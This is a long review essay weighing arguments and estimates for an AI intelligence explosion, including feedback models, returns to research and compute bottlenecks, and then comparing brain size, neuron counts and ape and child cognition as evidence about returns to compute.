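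If the rate is proportional to I^a and a is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in finite time. Few people expect this to happen literally. Ord shows that it requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If each round had to last at least a month, only a finite number could happen before any given date, so ability would stay finite, though it could still grow faster than exponentially for a while. Ord thinks the loop would probably reach some minimum duration, after which growth would settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

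Whether growth reaches infinity is also one of the few questions that don't depend on whether we use a scale or its logarithm, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But exponential growth becomes linear when we take logarithms.

These equations describe feedback, and their exponents differ from the returns to compute. Suppose that ability is the square root of effective compute, so returns are sublinear, and that AI systems work on making algorithms more efficient. Each time they quadruple effective compute, their ability doubles and they do research twice as fast. Suppose also that the easy ideas run out, so each quadrupling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Each quadrupling then takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7, so on paper infinitely many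 quadruplings fit into 48 months.

Now suppose that ability is the square of effective compute. Returns are superlinear, since each quadrupling of effective compute multiplies ability by 16. But if each quadrupling takes 20 times as much research as the one before, it takes 20/16, or 1.25, times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 15 and the third almost 19. The explosion fails despite the superlinear returns because the amount of research required grows faster than the researchers' ability.

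An explosion could happen without AI becoming more intelligent. Many recent models treat progress as an increase in efficiency, which lets the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its intelligence.

### The proportionality thesis and Thorstad's objections

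The philosopher David Chalmers stated the condition for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and fifty such generations would multiply intelligence by at least 117. If the gain instead halved each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers identified diminishing returns of this kind as a promising way to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion.

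The thesis sets no limit on how long a generation takes, so growth could be slow even if the thesis is true. It also assumes that we can measure intelligence in percentages, which requires a ratio scale.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers offers very little evidence for the hypothesis. Chalmers observes that a small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

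Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the rate of improvement in AI as the effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one of Bostrom's models, effort rises with intelligence while recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it. Intelligence then grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom bases the fall in recalcitrance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware, and assumes that roughly constant effort sustained it. But Thorstad cites economists who estimate that sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

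Thorstad argues more broadly that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad expects AI research to become less productive in the same way, and adds that energy, materials and the laws of physics will limit growth however clever the researchers are. Rapid growth often stops early. In 1960, a well-known hyperbolic model projected that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

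Thorstad's remaining argument from computing is that intelligence grows sublinearly with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and it seems absurd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Part of the evidence comes from Elo ratings. The argument is a fair objection to equating intelligence with hardware, but sublinear returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion, as the square-root example shows.

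The physical limits are real, but their existence doesn't show how far AI would get before reaching them. Thorstad and Gwern are partly arguing about different amounts of growth. Thorstad disputes that growth would continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but he concedes that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas may not prevent "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Gwern thinks an explosion would matter even if it stopped early, as long as it stopped well above human level.

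Software progress could accelerate even if new ideas get harder to find, because the supply of AI researchers could grow as well. Economists compare the two effects with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Each time total research input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

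*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, though in two of the three fields the plausible range extends below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the averages that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years when compute was also growing quickly, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from compute.

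### Bottlenecks in research

Thorstad's other objection is that a single slow step can stall growth. If we could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would become at most ten times faster.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a similar problem by separating two kinds of progress. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. It must also become more efficient, or the same computing power is spread more thinly over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When the uncertain inputs were drawn at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli doesn't regard this as the probability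 of an explosion. In another 37%, only the return for taking over tasks exceeded 1.

That model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if their number grew a thousandfold on the same hardware, most of them might be waiting for a turn. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the problem with the equation

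rate of improvement = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, both human and artificial. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The function F combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort.

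The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. An elasticity of zero means the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The table shows how much research effort would increase if labour grew while compute stayed the same, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

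| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, meaning progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that historical estimates don't meet this condition. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible.

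A ceiling can leave room for a large acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes this point with the second row of the table, where unlimited AI labour would still make software progress about 30 times faster.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

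Their other estimate assumes that useful experiments have to grow in size with the models that companies are developing. It measures the supply of experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the companies' main models. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers even as computation got cheaper, because each experiment needed so much more of it. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

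The two estimates conflict because they define the scarce input differently, and the data can't show which definition is right. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which especially weakens the second estimate. The first estimate isn't secure either, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices another way.

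In the comments on Davidson's post, one reader objected that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour had grown by only three or four. The reader argued that if neither could replace the other, a severe bottleneck should have appeared by now. Davidson agreed that this was a strong argument against the simple version of the model, but replied that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models had changed much less. The reader also imagined a company whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's. If that company would make much slower progress, the reader argued, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefit of faster thinking ran out exactly at the human level.

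Compute could prevent an explosion even if it isn't a strict bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI research spending goes on compute. With an elasticity of exactly 1, only the remaining third of research effort would benefit from additional AI labour, so the effective value of r would be a third of the central estimates. That would reduce it from 1.2 to 1.9 to about 0.4 to 0.6, too low for an explosion. They suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They would also check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations have enough compute to do that at the largest scale.

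## Brain size, neuron counts and intelligence in animals and people

Ho and Whitfill want to learn how much compute matters by giving researchers different amounts of it. We can't vary brain size this way, but we can compare the abilities of animals whose brains evolved to very different sizes. Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees usually start with brain mass, which is about 1.5 kilograms in humans and 400 grams in chimpanzees. Mass is only a rough guide to computing power because it includes supporting cells and wiring, so many neuroscientists prefer to count neurons, the cells that process signals.

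### How many neurons

For years, textbooks said that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name a source for the figure.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel had by then helped develop a new way of counting brain cells, the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes the procedure. Researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. The nuclei are suspended in a known volume of liquid, so researchers can calculate the total from a count of a small sample. They use a marker for NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, to distinguish neurons from other cells. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) applied the method to human brains and found an average of 86 billion neurons.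 About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) | – |
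| Gorilla | about 500 g | 33 billion (predicted) | 8.9 billion (estimated) |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,500 g | 257 billion | about 6 billion |

The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four male brains, a sample that only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found that used the same method examined five elderly women, and its data put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Counts of cortical neurons vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of about 10, 17 and 21 billion.

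The chimpanzee figure of 28 billion neurons, from Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), is a prediction from brain size, not a count. If we accept it, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, or between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many given the uncertainty in the human average. But because the prediction assumes that the number of neurons is nearly proportional to brain mass, the ratio of neurons adds little to the ratio of brain masses.

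### A scaled-up primate brain

That assumption comes from Herculano-Houzel's main finding, that brains scale differently in different groups of mammals. In rodents, brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.55, so ten times the neurons require a brain 35 times as heavy. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, spaced further apart. In primates the exponent is 1.06, so ten times the neurons require a brain only 11 times as heavy. This is why a capuchin monkey has more than twice as many neurons as a capybara, despite its smaller brain. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms.

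Herculano-Houzel derived the primate scaling rule without human data, then used it to predict that a primate with a 1.5-kilogram brain should have 93 billion neurons. The human count of 86 billion is within 10% of that. *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules* (Herculano-Houzel and Kaas, 2011) extended the rule to great apes. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain in its number of neurons.

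If Herculano-Houzel is right, humans needed only more of the usual kind of brain, not a new kind, which fits the view that compute is the main ingredient of intelligence. She also suggests that ability could rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combinations, and that there might be thresholds. Tripling the number of neurons in a large brain would then matter much more than tripling it in a small one. This is the exponential reading of the claim, applied to brains, but she offers it as an expectation and doesn't test it.

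A brain can use only the connections it has, and these grow much more slowly than the number of possible combinations, which rises exponentially with the number of neurons. The limited evidence that Herculano-Houzel cites suggests that synapses, the junctions between neurons, are about equally dense in all species, so their number is roughly proportional to brain size. Her team estimates that the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections grows as the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.84, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many with long-range connections.

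Other neuroscientists put more weight on how the brain is organised. In *Understanding the human brain*, DeCasien, Barton and Higham argue that natural selection enlarges particular brain systems, such as those for vision or smell, so the same overall size can mean different things in different species. Primates can also evolve large brains for their body size in different ways. In human ancestors the brain grew faster than the body, whereas in marmosets and their relatives the body shrank faster than the brain. They accept that brain size is related to cognition, but say the link is "in no way simple".

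In their review, DeCasien and colleagues report that the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, may be no larger than expected for a primate brain of human size. This counts against a popular account of reorganisation, in which the region is the seat of human intelligence because it seems unusually large. Herculano-Houzel agrees that changes in particular regions may matter. She and DeCasien's group disagree about how much of the human advantage brain size leaves unexplained, and neuron counts can't settle that.

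### Childhood as training time

If childhood is a training run for the brain, as Shulman suggests, we can roughly estimate the brain's training compute by multiplying its number of neurons by the years of childhood. Humans have about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If human childhood lasts two to three times as long, human training compute is about 6 to 9 times that of chimpanzees.

The estimate assumes that human and chimpanzee neurons do the same amount of work per second. Herculano-Houzel gives this some support, having found that neurons use about the same amount of glucose in mice, monkeys, baboons and humans. The estimate also assumes that learning stops at adulthood, which is false for people. The length of childhood depends on whether we end it at sexual maturity, at the first birth or when the young can feed themselves. If human childhood were 1.5 times as long as a chimpanzee's,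 the ratio of compute would fall to about 4.6. The estimate also leaves out what the young learn from, even though a child with teachers and a language learns more in an hour than a chimpanzee does.

Even so, including childhood lowers the exponent a power law would need. In the earlier illustration, where human ability is a thousand times a chimpanzee's, the exponent falls from 5 to between 3.1 and 3.9, which is still strongly superlinear.

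The risk of death limits how long a childhood can last. Shulman gave Patel the example of a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months. Only about one in a thousand would survive a childhood of 30 months, so nearly all the effort put into learning would be lost. The resources needed to produce one trained adult therefore rise exponentially with the length of training.

Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, offers the hypothesis that time also limited the human brain. In some AI systems, training compute has to grow with the square of the model's size. Gros infers that a person with a brain twice as large would need four times as long to grow up, or 60 years instead of 15, and would lag behind other people for most of that time. But a brain twice as large also performs twice as many operations per second, so four times the compute should take only twice as long,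 or 30 years. A childhood of that length would still be a serious disadvantage.

### Do bigger brains do better on tests?

Researchers have tested many species on the same problems and found that brain size predicts performance among non-human primates. A 2007 meta-analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues, cited by Herculano-Houzel, found that absolute brain size predicted a species' cognitive performance better than brain size relative to the body. For example, gorillas do better on the tests than capuchin monkeys, even though capuchins have much larger brains for their bodies.

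In 2014, Evan MacLean, Brian Hare and more than fifty colleagues published a much broader comparison. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the two tests they gave to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched a researcher move it somewhere else. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then swapped the cylinder for a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

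Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Hare had expected social group size to matter more, and most of the team had agreed beforehand that they never wanted to hear about absolute brain size again. In Edge's *Absolute Brain Size Matters*, Hare says he told a younger colleague to go back and find something else in the data. The result is somewhat more believable because the researchers didn't want it.

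However, the correlation between brain size and self-control may not hold outside one branch of the primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that it was significant in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals. Monkeys and apes were also the only group to do better than chance in the test with the moved food. The tests are narrow because they only require an animal to hold back a useless movement. Many researchers use "self-control" to mean giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is harder.

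Hare has also compared dog breeds, using about 7,000 dogs. Brain size mattered for two of the five kinds of intelligence his team measured. Dogs with larger brains remembered things for longer, but small dogs were better at waiting until a person's back was turned before stealing forbidden food.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Across distantly related groups, neither brain mass nor the total number of neurons ranks animals by intelligence as most people would. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the demands of the trunk. The cortex had about 6 billion, fewer than half as many as a human's. The count also fit the scaling rules poorly. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel had thought elephants probably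 followed something like the rodent rule, which predicted 23 billion neurons in the whole brain and 3 billion in the cortex. The whole brain had 11 times as many as predicted, and the cortex twice as many.

The idea that only cortical neurons matter for intelligence fits elephants and giraffes better than it fits whales. Giraffes have no more cortical neurons than rhesus monkeys, even though the giraffe cortex is more than five times as heavy, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. But the long-finned pilot whale seems to have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as a human.

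Defenders of the link between compute and intelligence point out that pilot whales mature sooner than people and have no hands for using tools. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman adds that an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, so a large brain uses a small share of its energy. Evolution could therefore enlarge the brain even if the extra intelligence brought little benefit. These explanations are plausible, but each adds another variable, and enough variables could make almost any ranking fit.

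Crows perform better than their neuron counts would predict. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match apes on the cylinder task, which tests whether an animal can hold back a useless movement. Bird brains are densely packed with neurons, which explains part of this, but a raven has only about 2 billion neurons, compared with a chimpanzee's 28 billion. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* suggests that absolute brain size may not be the best predictor of performance across distantly related groups. It also gives a reason to doubt that the task is a good test, since parrots do poorly on it but are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward.

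None of these studies can give us the shape of the curve, because success rates on a few tasks only put species in order.

### Ability in proportion to lifetime compute

A model proposed in 2022 tries to explain all these cases with one rule. It treats ability as proportional to "cumulative optimization power", the total number of operations that a brain or an artificial network performs while it learns. Ability would therefore grow linearly with compute, not exponentially.

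For brains, the calculation multiplies the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the number of seconds spent growing up. The result is about 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee, 10¹⁹ for a lizard, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a human. Most people would rank them by intelligence in the same order. Elephants fall below humans because most of their neurons are in the cerebellum and have few synapses each.

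The model's ranking of animals by intelligence rests on judgement. It is meant to be the order a committee of experts would choose, but no committee has ranked them. Even an agreed order couldn't show that ability is proportional to compute, since the order would be the same if ability rose with compute along any other curve. Synapse counts alone would also give the same order, so these examples don't show that time spent learning matters. The human total also counts 30 years of learning, whereas the cat's counts less than eight months, ending when it matures.

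The model fits the comparison between chimpanzees and humans especially poorly. It estimates that a raven has ten times the compute of a cat, slightly more than the estimated advantage of humans over chimpanzees. If ability were proportional to compute, ravens should outperform cats by at least as much as humans outperform chimpanzees. The proposed explanation is that human brains crossed a critical point at which people could learn from the stored knowledge of others through language. The model therefore also relies on a threshold to explain the one comparison that prompts most of the argument.

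### Yudkowsky's argument from the cost of brains

Yudkowsky makes the most careful attempt to infer returns from human evolution, using the brain's energy use rather than measurements of ability. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or to fighting disease. If an extra calorie did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems. When a species is roughly in equilibrium, an extra calorie should therefore provide roughly the same benefit wherever the body uses it.

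Suppose a mutation makes the brain more efficient, so it can do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to a house that is already bright enough, where more efficient bulbs just lower the electricity bill. But if more thinking is worth having, efficiency makes each unit of brain more valuable, and the brain should grow. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting leads people to spend more on light.

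Yudkowsky infers from the growth of human ancestors' brains that larger brains still significantly improved cognition, and that better cognition still significantly increased reproduction.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument establishes the direction of the returns but not their size. He also gives better algorithms most of the credit, because the size of an organ can evolve quickly, and humans would have appeared much sooner if enlarging an early ancestor's brain fourfold had been enough. This limits how far the argument supports the claim about compute. If better algorithms account for most of the gain in intelligence, we don't know what the extra neurons would have achieved without them, and the returns to hardware alone could be logarithmic.

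The effects of hardware and algorithms may also be hard to separate. Yudkowsky notes that a better algorithm helps more in a larger brain, so improving either one raises the returns to improving the other. In a spider-sized brain, many useful improvements to the algorithm would have brought too small an advantage to spread through the population.

Another possible reason for the growth is that energy became easier to obtain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day. The 60 billion neurons that separate modern humans from an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would then need 360 kilocalories a day, more than a great ape could easily add to its diet. Cooking makes food quicker to eat and releases more of its energy. If human ancestors suddenly had more energy to spare, their brains could have grown even if each extra neuron brought less benefit than the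 last. The argument from the brain's energy use doesn't rule this out, because it treats the energy supply as fixed.

### What fossils add

Fossil skulls let us follow the growth in stages. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas used the primate rule to convert skull volumes into neuron counts.

| Group | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
| Several early species of *Homo* | 50–60 billion |
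| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |
| Modern humans | about 86 billion |

These figures support Yudkowsky's point that human intelligence didn't need exponentially more hardware, since the whole increase is about threefold. But they fit badly with the idea that each addition of neurons brought a proportionate leap in what people could do. *Homo erectus* already had more than twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee, yet farming, writing and spacecraft all came within roughly the last 12,000 years, long after brains had reached their present size. A further increase in neurons therefore can't explain these achievements, and accumulated culture is the obvious candidate.

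Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and possibly larger, but DeCasien and colleagues report that modern human brains are rounder, with larger parietal regions (towards the top and back) and a larger cerebellum. Any mental advantage modern humans had over Neanderthals would have to come from organisation or culture, not from size. Yudkowsky argues from Neanderthals that natural selection can't have been pushing hard for larger brains in recent times. Difficult births limit the size of a baby's head, which might explain why brains stopped growing even if larger ones would have been much more intelligent. But if Neanderthals managed with larger heads, that limit probably wasn't absolute. The benefit of larger brains to reproduction had therefore levelled off, but they might still have increased intelligence, since cleverer people need not have more children.

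Like Neanderthals, small-brained human relatives suggest that brain size alone doesn't determine intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of roughly 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists found stone tools in the same cave. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain less than half the size of ours and lived as recently as about 300,000 years ago. If *floresiensis* made those tools, a chimpanzee-sized brain with a different organisation or a richer culture could do things that chimpanzees don't do in the wild. However, skulls show only a brain's size and shape, and researchers can't test the intelligence of an extinct species directly.

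### Brain volume and IQ in living people

Shulman told Patel that large studies using brain scans and cognitive tests of living people put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.25 to 0.3, though some estimates are nearer 0.2. A correlation of 0.25 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman gives a range of 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the cognitive tests, which would raise the share to between 9% and 16%. He also cites a genetic correlation of 0.24, which suggests that some of the same genes affect both traits.

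Part of the link between brain size and test scores may not be causal. Yudkowsky mentions childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites, either of which could affect both. Comparing siblings removes many such differences, because siblings usually share a home and a diet. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2000 study by Thomas Schoenemann and colleagues that found no significant correlation within families. But small samples can easily miss a weak effect, and larger studies of siblings have since found a correlation of a little under 0.2. This makes it more likely that brain size has a small effect of its own.

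Shulman used the correlation between brain size and ability to estimate how much doubling the brain would raise ability. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, and he treated a doubling as about eight standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.25, we should expect ability to rise by a quarter of that, or two standard deviations, which is 30 points on an IQ test. He wanted to explain why human brains haven't kept growing. Doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy use from 20% to 40%, and during a famine or an epidemic that could outweigh the benefit of the extra ability.

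Thirty points would be a large gain for a person, but it is far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, though, as Shulman's figure of eight standard deviations suggests. If each step adds 10% of the original size, doubling takes ten steps and the predicted gain is 37 points. If each step adds 10% of the current size, doubling takes just over seven steps and the predicted gain is 27 points. Using eight steps and correlations from 0.2 to 0.4 gives gains of 24 to 48 points.

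A more serious problem is that nobody has a brain eight standard deviations larger than average. If brain sizes followed a normal curve, fewer than one person in a quadrillion would have one that large. The correlation comes from people whose brains mostly differ in size by 10% or 20%, and a relationship that looks linear over that range could become steeper or flatter outside it.

Running the calculation backwards shows how wrong it could be. A chimpanzee's brain is between 7 and 14 standard deviations smaller than a human's, depending on how we count them, and the predicted IQ is about 70 at 7 standard deviations and about 50 at 14. Most people with scores in that range can talk, but no chimpanzee can. Either the relationship between brain size and intelligence is much steeper outside the human range, or most of the difference between the species comes from something other than size.

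Differences between people may also have other causes than differences between species. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying her primate rule to individuals, because a person with a larger brain doesn't necessarily have more neurons. In preliminary work on rats of the same age, her team found no correlation between brain size and neuron count. Goriely found no clear pattern in the five women's brains either, and the second-lightest had the most neurons. However, when breeding changes brain size, the number of neurons does seem to change too. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) compared guppies from lines bred for large and small brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass, and the number of neurons had changed to match.

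The human correlation between brain size and intelligence could understate the effect of extra neurons if much of the variation in volume between people has nothing to do with neurons, or overstate it if nutrition and health explain part of the link. It does show that brain size has no dramatic effect within the range we can observe. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large. By Shulman's method, such a brain would add about 9 IQ points. John von Neumann produced far more than twice the normal amount of scientific work without having a brain twice the normal size, so other factors must be able to make a large difference without much extra brain tissue.

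### Drawing a curve through apes and humans

When Astral Codex Ten added rhesus monkeys to the comparison, an exponential relationship remained possible because the step from ape to human added more neurons than the step from monkey to ape. This is less clear for cortical neurons. Rhesus monkeys have 1.7 billion, gorillas 8.9 billion and humans 16 billion, so each step adds about 7 billion. An exponential would then multiply ability by about the same factor both times, which would not explain why only the second step led to language and technology. A threshold, a longer childhood or a change in brain organisation still could. If the higher human estimate of 21 billion is right, the second step adds 12 billion and an exponential becomes plausible again.

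All the curves still fit if we use only chimpanzees and humans, but they make very different predictions. Suppose that humans have 7.5 times the training compute of chimpanzees, the middle of the estimated range, and again a thousand times the ability. The table shows what different curves through those two points predict at twice the human compute.

| Curve through both species | Predicted ability after doubling human compute |
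|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.3 times human |
| Power law with an exponent of 3.4 | 11 times human |
| Exponential | about 2,900 times human |
| Threshold that humans have already crossed | possibly no change |

The comparison can't tell us whether another doubling would add a third to human ability or multiply it by thousands.

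## Behavioural experiments on chimpanzees and children

The thousandfold gap in ability behind those curves was only an illustration. To estimate the actual gap between individuals, psychologists give apes and people the same problems. They usually test young children, because adults' scores would also reflect years of schooling.

### Children and apes on the same tests

The best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. They should have outperformed the apes by a similar margin on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans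 are specialised for learning from others.

Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. In the physical tasks, they tracked a reward as cups moved around, chose the larger of two amounts, worked out from a rattle which cup held food, and used a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they watched a person solve a problem and then tried it themselves, followed a person's gaze or pointing, and worked out what someone was trying and failing to do. The table shows the share of correct responses.

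| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for specialised social skills and no support for general intelligence. The children were not necessarily twice as able socially, because someone guessing would score a third or a half on some tasks and zero on others.

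The overall social score is the average of the three rows below it. Social learning, which had only three trials, accounts for about two thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees on that score. Without social learning, the children's lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

Chimpanzees and children also differed widely on individual physical tasks, despite tying overall. When the reward was out of reach, 74% of the chimpanzees got it with the stick, compared with 23% of the children. But the children did better on the other three causality tasks, scoring 85% against 61% when they had to use the rattle. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

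### Rearing, testers and age

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that experiments like this confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing and test setting. The children grew up in families and took the tests in a laboratory with a parent, while the apes grew up in institutions and took the tests in cages. A two-year-old child has lived since birth with people who point at things, so a test of pointing partly measures practice.

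Small differences in procedure can matter too. Another team reported that one-year-old children would gesture from a distance towards something they couldn't reach, whereas apes first moved as close as possible. But the children were less than two metres from the object, while the apes were six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues put food at distances more like those in the children's test, about half of 166 chimpanzees gestured from where they were, much like the children.

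Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of rearing more directly by giving tasks from the same battery to a few apes that had grown up communicating intensively with people. These apes did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially on communication, and scored about as well as the children in the 2007 study. Leavens and colleagues say this refutes Herrmann's claim about communication. The result weakens the case for an inborn social specialisation, but if growing up among people raises an ape's score this much, culture matters even more to the gap between apes and children than the original results suggested.

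Using human testers is a less serious problem. Herrmann and colleagues point out that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament, and boldness didn't predict social scores.

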